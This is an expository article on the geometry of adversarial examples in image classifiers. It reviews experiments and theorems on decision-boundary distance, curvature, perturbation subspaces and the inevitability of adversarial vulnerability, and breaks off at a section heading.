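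In high dimensions the classifier is nearly perfect, because almost all the volume of a ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Along any one axis, a random point in a ball of radius 1 is typically only about 1/√d from the centre, which is 0.018 when d = 3,072. If the centre of the right-hand ball is a = 0.1 from the boundary, nearly every point in that ball is also about 0.1 from the boundary and on the correct side. The classifier therefore labels these points correctly, but an attacker can move any of them across with a push of little more than 0.1. A random push of the same length typically moves a point only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary.

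Sutton and colleagues prove a bound for each of the three properties. For points spread evenly through the balls, with perturbations of length at most r, the bounds are:

| Event | Probability at most | With a = 0.1, r = 0.2, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels a random point | ½(1 − a²)^(d/2) | 1 in 10 million |
| No perturbation of length r or less produces a wrong label | ½(1 − (r − a)²)^(d/2) | 1 in 10 million |
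| A random perturbation from a ball of radius r produces a wrong label | (1 − (a/(1 + r))²)^(d/2) | 1 in 45,000 |

All three probabilities shrink exponentially as d grows. Another theorem shows that the gradient of the loss at a data point gives the best direction of attack, so an attacker can find that direction with one calculation, while a random search would need an enormous number of tries. In the journal version, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extend the results to less even distributions and to curved boundaries.

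They also describe a case where noise does find the errors. In this case, the balls are replaced by two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary. The classes are perfectly separable but have no gap between them, and in high dimensions nearly all the points lie close to the shared face. Their typical distance from the boundary shrinks towards zero as d grows, at the same rate as the part of a random push that points towards it. The chance that random noise changes a label therefore stays above a fixed level, however many dimensions there are. So noise misses nearby errors only when typical points lie some distance from the boundary. That distance can be tiny compared with the noise, as long as it is large compared with the noise's component towards the boundary.

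The two-ball model assumes that the distance a is small. It explains why random sampling misses errors at that distance, but not why a trained network has errors so close to its data.

### Two thousand tries per image

Sutton's group looked for the same combination in real networks. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a network to tell the two classes apart. On average, these networks classified 94.1% of test images correctly. The group then attacked each correctly classified image by computing one gradient and moving the image along that direction in small steps, until the predicted label changed or the total change reached a Euclidean length of 5. The attack succeeded on 79.5% of these images, averaged over the 45 tasks.

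For every image that the attack could fool, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. In so many dimensions, nearly all of these perturbations are about as long as the radius. The table shows the share of attackable test images that a network misclassified at least once in 2,000 tries:

| Radius, as a multiple of the attack's length | Lowest of the 45 tasks | Highest of the 45 tasks |
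|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 16.57% |
| 10 | 4.73% | 58.79% |

An image counts as fooled if even one try succeeds, so the chance that any single perturbation succeeds is much lower than the share of images fooled. Even for images that could be fooled by noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, most tries failed. The label changed in 83 of 2,000 tries (4.15%) for one picture of a cat, and in 0.2% of tries for one of an aeroplane.

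These rates are low, but they are far higher than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random perturbation from a ball of radius r crosses a flat boundary at distance s with a probability of at most ½(1 − s²/r²)^(d/2). When r is ten times s, this bound is about 1 in 10 million for CIFAR-10. Two thousand tries per image should therefore fool a network on at most about one image in 5,000, but they fooled the networks on between 5% and 59% of images.

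The attack probably overstated the distance to the boundary. A single gradient gives only a rough direction. At the smallest radius, the few random perturbations that succeeded were no larger than the attack's perturbation of the same image, so the attack had not found the nearest error for those images. A flat boundary at about a third of the attack's distance would explain the 4.15% rate for the cat. A boundary that bends towards the image could also explain it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. If the true distances are shorter than the attack's, the contrast between random and worst-case perturbations is even greater than the multiples in the table.

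The group repeated the test on two ready-made ImageNet networks, whose inputs have 150,528 values. The attack made one network misclassify 94.2% of the images it had classified correctly, and the other 97.1%. Random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of these images, and smaller ones caused almost none. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the larger number of dimensions may explain the lower rates, as their theorems predict. But these networks also differ from the CIFAR-10 ones in design, training data and number of labels, so dimension may not be the only cause.

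### What a clean random test rules out

Suppose a network correctly labels 2,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate under that noise is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, the half-space formula then puts it at least 2.97σ from the image, about one nineteenth of the typical length of the noise. The test would almost certainly miss an error at a distance of one tenth of that length, and ruling one out would take about 200 million noisy copies. If the boundary can have any shape, the test can't establish a minimum distance, because the noisy copies could all miss a small enough region of errors right beside the image.

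A noisy copy that the network gets wrong is more informative than one it gets right. Like a successful attack, it proves that an error exists and that the nearest error is no farther from the clean image than this copy is. If the boundary is flat, the rate of such errors determines the exact distance to the nearest one. For boundaries of other shapes, a theorem that Ford and colleagues use still limits how far typical noisy copies can be from an error, but not how far the clean image can be.

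Testing with random noise measures what *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls probabilistic robustness, the probability that the label stays correct under random perturbations. The paper's benchmark of 229 trained models indicates that methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness protect less against worst-case attacks than adversarial training does. A network can score close to 100% under random noise and 0% against an attacker because the two tests measure different quantities.

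Random noise rarely produces an error even in the flat-boundary example, where errors fill half of the input space, so its low success rate does not suggest that the optimiser creates the errors it finds. Random sampling can show that an error is unlikely under one kind of noise. The probability may be different under fog, blur or a change of camera angle, which alter many pixels together instead of shifting each one independently.

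## Are the errors isolated points or broad regions?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets". In their closing discussion, they guessed that these errors might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that there is one close to virtually every test image. They acknowledged that they did not know how often such errors occur.

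An adversarial example that is an isolated point stops fooling the network as soon as a printer or camera slightly alters the image. If the example lies in a broad region of errors, it survives small alterations, and an attacker can use any point in the region instead of having to find an exact one.

### The rational-number classifier

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into an exact classifier. Its input is a real number, and the correct label is the number's sign. The classifier labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers) incorrectly. A number picked at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no mistakes on a random test set. Yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every input. For example, the classifier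 is right about √2 = 1.41421356… but wrong about 1.4142, which is rational and differs from √2 by only 0.000014. Including more digits of √2 gives even closer errors.

Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why a network would learn such a strange rule. In fact a network cannot learn it, because its scores change continuously with the input. For each of AlexNet's eight layers, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound, between 2.75 and 11, on how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Leaving out the normalisation steps between layers, the product of these bounds is about 790,000, so a perturbation of length r can change the scores by at most about 790,000 times r.

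That limit is very loose but finite. If a wrong label scores strictly higher than every other label at some point, it must also do so throughout a small ball around that point, so errors cannot be isolated points. The same holds for the right label, so every correctly classified photograph has a small ball around it that contains no errors, and the errors cannot be dense. Because the limit is so loose, however, these balls might be much smaller than one step of a pixel value. A weaker version of the pockets hypothesis therefore remains possible, in which the errors near a photograph form a great many small, separate regions.

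### Horses and frogs in the noise

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues instead that the errors form broad regions. In a linear classifier, any perturbation that points even partly towards the boundary will cross it if it is long enough, so the errors fill everything on the far side. The paper tests whether a network behaves similarly by moving a handwritten 4 in both directions along the line given by the fast gradient sign method. The ten class scores change in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels hold over long unbroken stretches.

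In 2015, Goodfellow called it a myth that adversarial examples occur in small pockets. He said that networks misclassify most arbitrary points in input space, citing one that classified about 70% of random-noise images as horses. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* counts a network as wrong if it gives any label a probability above 0.5 on an image of pure Gaussian noise. By this standard, an MNIST network was wrong on 98.35% of 10,000 noise images, and a CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 93.4% of 1,000, classifying about half of those as frogs.

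These regions are broad, but they lie far from any photograph, so the errors in them are not adversarial examples. The same paper reports a network that learned to make no errors on Gaussian noise without losing accuracy on clean images, so this kind of error is easy to remove. Researchers had to measure near photographs to find out whether the errors there also form broad regions.

### Shaking an adversarial image

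In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added random noise to images that an attack had already altered and checked whether the network still gave them the wrong label. They tested two MNIST classifiers and OverFeat, a network for ImageNet photographs, using 125 adversarial images for each classifier and 100 noisy copies at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the attack's distortion.

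The adversarial images were not isolated points. The wrong label disappeared completely only when the added noise was considerably stronger than the original distortion. The unaltered images were even more stable. In the ImageNet tests the outcome was nearly all-or-nothing, with either every noisy copy of an image keeping its label or every copy losing it.

This is weaker evidence for broad regions than it seems, because random noise is as unlikely to leave a region of errors as to find one. OverFeat's images have 146,523 values. If the boundary is flat, noise of the same length as the attack's distortion typically moves an image towards or away from it by only 1/383 of that length. An adversarial image that lies past the boundary by 1% of the distortion's length is then almost four standard deviations past it, so nearly all of its noisy copies will keep the wrong label. The experiment rules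 out ball-shaped pockets much smaller than the distortion, since noise in any direction would leave them, but not regions that are very thin in one direction and extend a long way in the others.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Another approach is to count the directions in which an attacker can reach an error. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took a single image and looked for perturbations, all with the same maximum length and at right angles to one another, that each fooled the network. For one fully connected MNIST network and a length of 5, they found an average of 44.28 perturbations per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of these perturbations, also of length 5, fooled the network 99% of the time. On a convolutional network, the design usually used for images, they found an average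 of 15.18 perturbations, and mixtures worked 80% of the time.

A flat boundary can produce numbers like these. Suppose that it lies at distance s from the image and that several perpendicular perturbations, of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, each just reach it. Then

(s/ℓ₁)² + (s/ℓ₂)² + … ≤ 1.

Each ratio s/ℓ is the cosine of the angle between that perturbation and the shortest route, and the squared cosines of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. If all the perturbations have length 5, there can be up to (5/s)² of them. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.75 therefore allows 44, all slanting around the shortest route like the ribs of an umbrella around its stick. Tramèr and colleagues prove this limit and use it to construct their directions. Their counts show that an attacker has many routes to an error, but a length of 5 is large for MNIST. Szegedy's group had fooled a network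 on every digit with about a third of that distortion.

The counts are also inexact, because Tramèr's group clipped pixel values to the valid range after computing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues later repeated this step on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular.

### Fifty directions around each photograph

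The most detailed measurements near photographs come from this last group, at the University of Tübingen. They ran a search for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly.

1. An optimiser looked for the shortest perturbation that gave the image any wrong label while keeping every pixel value valid.
2. It then looked for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on.
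3. It stopped after 50 directions, which it reached for all 100 images.

This tests the boundary's shape more strictly than the earlier count. If the boundary is flat and the first perturbation takes the shortest route to it, then s/ℓ₁ = 1 and the inequality rules out any further perpendicular directions, because they all run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With nine wrong labels, there could be nine flat boundaries and so up to nine shortest routes. Reaching 50 requires either longer, slanted routes or a curved boundary.

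Paiton and colleagues publish the results for the first ten directions as accuracies, which correspond to the following numbers of misclassified images out of 100:

| Length of perturbation | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
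| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For 89 of the 100 images, even the tenth direction leads to an error within a distance of 0.25. If a single flat boundary could be reached within that distance along ten mutually perpendicular directions, it would have to lie within 0.25/√10, or about 0.08, of the image. Yet for at least 43 of these images, the first search found no error within 0.1. Either those images have more than one boundary nearby, or their boundary bends, or the optimiser missed a route at least a fifth shorter than the one it found. Attacks often miss shorter routes, so the first ten directions alone cannot rule out a single flat boundary.

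To check what lies between the directions found for an image, the group mixed them with random weights, drew 100 mixtures for each subspace, and searched along each one until the label changed. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added directions, but at a slowing rate. In most of the two-dimensional slices they plotted, the boundary also ran smoothly from one direction to the next, although in some it was much farther away in between. This is the best evidence so far against small, separate pockets of error, because an attacker who turns from one error towards another usually stays close to the boundary.

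These measurements leave out every mixture whose boundary point had invalid pixel values, up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network. A long perturbation is more likely than a short one to push some pixel out of range, so the reported distances are probably too short on average. Many mixtures would also be excluded if the boundary were perfectly flat, since half of all random directions point away from it.

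A second, larger network design gave similar results, and so did repeating the random draws. On MNIST, results were also consistent across networks trained from five random starting points. The search was less successful on MNIST, finding fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits, perhaps because most MNIST pixels are already at the edge of their valid range. On CIFAR-10, 50 directions is only 1.6% of the 3,072 that an image has.

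### How the boundary bends

The curvature of a plane curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. The boundary between two labels in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,071 dimensions, and its principal curvatures measure how much it bends along each of 3,071 perpendicular directions. They are the eigenvalues of the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the line perpendicular to the boundary turns as a point moves along the boundary. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary curves around the image and negative where it curves away. At the boundary point closest to the image, a positive curvature cannot exceed 1 divided by the distance from that point to the image, or some other part of the boundary would be closer.

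Most image networks use units that produce a boundary of flat pieces joined at creases, and this definition fails at the creases. The Tübingen group therefore trained networks with smooth units. They also tested their curvature formula on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius, and it was correct to at least 14 decimal places. Two formulas from earlier papers failed the same test, one by as much as 150,000, though the group acknowledges the formulas may be right in the situations those papers covered.

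They then measured curvature at boundary points near 50 images, using ten directions for each. The boundary was more curved between a photograph and an adversarial image than between two photographs. It was also more curved within the subspaces that the search had found than within random ones. The search itself may partly explain this second difference, since an optimiser selects directions in which the scores change quickly, and the scores can bend more in those directions.

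In the ordinary networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative. Where the boundary curves away from an image, the region with the wrong label bulges towards it, and a set of separate bulges would resemble Szegedy's pockets. The random mixtures are evidence against the bulges being separate, at least in the directions where the group could measure the distance.

Adversarial training changed the boundary much more than network design did. It moved the boundary farther away, as the table shows, made it flatter, and made its distance vary less with direction. In eight of the ten classes, the errors around an image had a more varied mix of wrong labels. With the larger design, this was true of only six classes.

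The flattening depends on the attack used during training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that when ImageNet networks were trained against a one-step gradient attack, the loss curved sharply close to the images. This curvature made the gradient a poor guide, so the one-step attack became weak while stronger attacks still worked. The cosine of the angle between one-step and many-step perturbations fell from 0.13 in an ordinary network to 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

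### Attacks in random subspaces

An optimiser chose the 50 directions around each photograph, so we can learn little from them about the other 3,022. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) took a fairer sample in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they restricted projected gradient descent to a subspace defined by a random set of either pixel values or perpendicular directions.

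The attacks became markedly less successful only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues also found that success depended on the size limit ε and the fraction m/d of dimensions available only through a single combined quantity:

- ε × √(m/d) when ε limits the Euclidean length;
- ε × m/d when ε limits the change to any single value.

The first is the square-root rule for the distance to a flat boundary, which also holds for the success rate of a standard attack. The second also follows from a linear score. If an attacker may change each of m values by ε, the effects add up, so the score moves in proportion to m. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a limit on each value 100 times as large to move the score equally far.

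A random subspace will almost certainly miss the error nearest to an image, so each successful attack found a different error, farther away. Small, separate pockets of error would not explain why these attacks follow the rule for a flat boundary so closely.

### Everything a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (March 2026) consider every possible image to which a network gives a certain label, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. This set, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for cats, is much larger than the set of errors around one photograph. To sample from it, they generate an image of uniform random noise and alter it by gradient ascent until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9. They do this about a million times and estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy.

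Salvatore and colleagues use two estimates. The first, the participation ratio, is calculated from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along a set of uncorrelated perpendicular axes:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The first estimate equals 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and the full number of dimensions if the variance is the same along every axis. The second estimate compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions these distances are almost equal, so the closer their ratio is to 1, the higher the estimate. With too few samples, this method underestimates the dimension.

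| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The authors conclude that a network's idea of a cat fills nearly all of image space, and that any photograph is therefore close to something the network would call a cat. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a cube of D dimensions with sides of length 1. The average squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is approximately

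(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The point and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, so each of these directions adds 1/6 on average. The second term is the gap that remains, if any, in the directions where the ellipsoid does extend. For D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. The authors report that it drops to about 50 when d = 3,072.

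They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust the network, the lower the dimension of its samples and the farther the starting noise had to move. Some samples look like real horses, dogs or deer, but only for the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest dimension. All the others look like noise.

### Where the 3,060 dimensions come from

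Researchers have had trouble before with dimension estimates based on optimised images. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested detectors that recognise adversarial examples using a dimension estimate computed from nearest neighbours inside the network. On CIFAR-10, a detector caught 89% of one attack's examples when the attack stopped just past the boundary. When the attack aimed for more confident errors, a detector trained on such examples caught only 43%. The estimate was supposed to describe the region of errors, but it depended heavily on the attack's settings.

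The participation ratios reported by Salvatore's group may simply reflect the starting noise. Uniform noise has the same variance along every axis, so its true participation ratio equals the number of input dimensions, D, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. An estimate from N samples comes out slightly lower, at about D/(1 + D/N). A million images of pure noise, before any gradient ascent, would give about 3,063, almost exactly the figure reported for the ordinary network's cats, ships and frogs. On ImageNet, where D = 150,528, the same number of noise images would give about 131,000, and the reported figure for an ordinary network is "over 130,000".

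The agreement arises because gradient ascent in an ordinary network can reach any label by changing the starting image very little, so each sample is still essentially the noise image it started from. If gradient ascent had started from photographs instead, the samples would be slightly altered photographs, and their participation ratio would probably be close to that of natural images. The estimate would differ by a factor of 100 or more, even though the set is the same.

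None of the authors' several controls tests whether the dimensions came from the starting noise. They confirmed that the participation ratio on CIFAR-10 had settled by a million samples, and they repeated the main analysis on ImageNet. They started some journeys from photographs, but only to compare distances, which were slightly shorter than from noise. They also studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The set of images matching a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom". The authors take this as a sign of how far machine perception is from ours, but one would also expect it if the dimensions came from the noise.

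A network's probabilities change continuously, so every image with a probability above 0.9 has a small ball of such images around it. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of these images therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in any network, however robust. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a particular collection of samples spreads out.

The starting noise may also account for part of the correlation with robust accuracy. For the networks with the lowest dimensions, the samples moved an average squared distance of about 600 from their starting noise. Two unrelated noise images are only about 512 apart on the same measure, so hardly anything of the starting image can be left. The samples then reflect what the network responds to, which is less varied than noise. Robust accuracy measures how hard it is to change a network's answer starting from a photograph, and the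 distance moved measures the same thing starting from noise. The two are therefore probably related, and the measured dimension falls as the distance grows. Testing whether high dimension causes the vulnerability would require training a network to have a lower dimension by some means other than adversarial training and then attacking it. The 18 networks were existing ones that had not been trained for this purpose.

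### High dimension without large volume

A set with many dimensions can have hardly any volume, although Salvatore and colleagues infer large volume from high dimension on the grounds that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images, for example, has sides of length 1 and a volume of 1. A smaller cube inside it, with sides of 0.9, has the same number of dimensions and the same participation ratio, 3,072, because shrinking a set equally in all directions leaves the ratio unchanged. But its volume is 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 1 in 10¹⁴¹.

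The participation ratio can even fall while the volume rises. If a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of 0.01 is stretched along one axis to length 1, its volume becomes 100 times as large. But about 77% of the variance then lies along that axis, so the participation ratio drops from 3,072 to about 1.7.

Nor can every class fill nearly all of image space. An image cannot have a probability above 0.9 for two labels at once, so the ten sets do not overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the cube. The ellipsoid model does not bring them close enough either. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, while an attacker who changes every value by the usual limit of 8/255 moves the image by only 1.7. (The formula itself gives a squared distance of about 11 for the radii the authors used, less than their reported 50, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. That is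 still a distance of 3.3.)

The journeys do show that, in an ordinary network, a short path leads from almost any noise image to any label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already reported something similar in 2014, for the CIFAR-10 network that classified so many noise images as frogs. That network classified none of the 1,000 noise images as a truck with high confidence, so the truck region must take up very little of the space that such noise covers. Yet a single gradient step towards "truck" from a noise image succeeded every time.

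## Must every accurate classifier have adversarial examples?

Every measurement so far was made on particular trained networks. The best-known theorems about all possible classifiers rest on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, this property means that almost every point lies close to any set with non-negligible probability.

### Errors on a sphere

The points at distance 1 from the origin form a sphere. In three dimensions, a random point on the sphere is equally likely to have any height between −1 at the south pole and 1 at the north pole. In n dimensions, a typical height is only about 1/√n, as in the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues. With n = 500, heights have a standard deviation of 0.045, and about 97% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator.

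Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of this sphere, and we can place those errors anywhere. A cap around one pole keeps them as far from the other points, on average, as any arrangement can. On a globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, heights follow a bell curve, and the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33/√500 = 0.104. Nearly all points are close to the equator, so their average distance from the cap is also about 0.104.

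Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove this for every classifier, whatever its design. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. For n = 500 this gives:

| Error rate | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|
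| 1 in 100 | 0.104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 |

Making the classifier 10,000 times as accurate only doubles the distance.

To test networks against this limit, the group used two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A classifier can do this perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. The group trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere, which cannot change the correct label, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

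Half of the 20 million test points came from the inner sphere. The network misclassified none of them, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million. The limit on the distance for that rate is 0.22, and the network therefore reached at most about 80% of it. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data, and measured them while their errors were still frequent enough to count. All came close to the limit, so on this task the error rate alone accounts for nearly all of the vulnerability.

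The errors themselves were avoidable. The simplest of the three designs has a boundary of the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation. It makes no errors if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, this network found such a solution and had no adversarial examples on either sphere. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, although the estimated error rate was only about 1 in 10²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the bad coefficients average out. An attacker can instead push the point towards a single bad axis.

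### From one error to almost every point

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution. It uses the distribution's concentration function α(b), which is the largest share of points that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. The proof starts by assuming that the classifier's error rate is larger than α(b).

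1. Suppose that at least half of all points were farther than b from every error.
2. Then all but a share α(b) of the points would lie within b of that half.
3. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one of them would lie within b of that half, which contradicts step 1.
4. More than half of all points therefore lie within b of an error. Those points are themselves a set with more than half of the probability, so going a further distance b₂ reaches all but a share α(b₂).

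The theorem assumes the classifier makes some errors, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. How much an attacker must change an input depends on the distribution of inputs. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result that when all strings of n bits are equally likely, changing about √n bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. If the errors are as far as possible from the other strings, this takes about 116 changes in a string of 10,000 bits.

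Suppose that every possible image with values between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. At least half of all images are then within a Euclidean distance of 0.93 of an error, and at least 99% are within 1.86, however many values an image has. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74, so these distances would matter in practice. But nearly all of these equally likely images are static, so the result doesn't directly apply to the photographs that classifiers have to label.

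### Bounds that cover a perfect classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not require the classifier to make errors. They do require each class to be spread out. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube of possible images, on a scale where a perfectly even spread has density 1. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then for a random image of the class, the chance that it has a different label already, or gets one within a Euclidean distance ε, is at least

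1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected it to π.)

The other labels fill at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure nearly every point lies within ε of them. The remaining safe points have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), so if a class has peak density U, the probability that one of its points is safe is at most U times that volume. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises such results as showing that when a sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sizeable regions, most points are close to a region other than their own.

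The theorem covers perfect classifiers only because any change of label counts as a success, even if the picture now shows something else. It would also hold for Freiesleben's perfect classifier, which has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The theorem even applies to the labels that people give, so if photographs of frogs were spread out enough, nearly every one would be a tiny step from a picture that people would not call a frog. That seems false, so photographs are probably not spread out enough.

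Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the assumption about density with one about how images arise. They imagine a generator that turns d random Gaussian numbers into an image. If it is smooth, so that moving the Gaussian numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much, and if no label covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

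1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average length matches that of the Gaussian numbers, their average length is close to √d, and the perturbation is about 2/√d times L as a fraction of that length. For L = 1, this is a fifth of the image's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. The fraction depends on d, the number of independent ways in which images vary, rather than on the number of pixels.

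| Work | Assumption about the data | Must the classifier make errors? | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere | Yes | A wrong label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Yes | A wrong label |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a limited peak density on a sphere or cube | No | Any label other than the original image's class |
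| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | No | Any change of label |

### How much room photographs take up

The assumption about U is very demanding. For CIFAR-10 images and a distance of 1.74, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is above zero only if U is less than about 146,000. If a class's images never used the brightest of the 256 levels for any value but were otherwise spread evenly, they would occupy (255/256)³⁰⁷² of the cube, or about 1 part in 167,000. U would then be at least 167,000, and the bound would guarantee nothing. (For ten labels with equal shares of the cube, a sharper version of the bound still gives a guarantee with one unused level, but not with two.) Real photographs of frogs are confined to a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

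Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness requires this kind of confinement. They call it "concentration", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Suppose the data lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and some classifier withstands all perturbations of length up to ε, except on a share δ of the data. Then at least one class has all but δ of its probability inside a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). This is because the safe points of a class lie deeper than ε inside the region with its label, and in many dimensions very little of the volume is that deep. Similarly, the cube of all images loses nearly all its volume when its sides shrink by a tenth.

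Localisation alone does not ensure that a robust classifier exists, since two classes might be concentrated in the same small region. But if each class has its own small region and these regions are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each region's label to everything within ε of it is robust. Pal and colleagues construct an example on a sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point P, with its density rising to infinity at P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the first class has infinite peak density, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples here. A flat cut around P separates the classes. Members of the first class are equally likely to be at any distance from P up to 0.1, so a perturbation of length 0.01 can move only a tenth of them across the cut. In high dimensions, it can move almost none of the second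 class across.

This proves that robust classifiers exist for some high-dimensional data, but not that training would find one, or that photographs are separated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first requirement, localisation, by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class had a box with a volume of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁶⁷. With only 300 photographs per class, they had to add flipped, cropped and filtered copies to give the box any volume at all, so these figures are rough, but only a very large error would matter. With boxes this small, the bound guarantees nothing until a typical pixel value changes by about half its full range, which would ruin the picture.

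Measured distances are also far below the theoretical limits. For CIFAR-10, with a generator that has d = 100, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that changes of at most 10% of an image's length can alter any classifier's label for at least a quarter of images. The corresponding distance was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows for a classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, though it does not establish that one exists.

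Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a set that contains 1% of digits and is an average distance of 6.59 from digits overall. A classifier whose errors formed that set would be about five times as robust as a real network they trained, which misclassified 0.7% of digits and had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A small error rate therefore does not force the errors to be close on digits, as it does on the sphere.

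### The same pictures with more pixels

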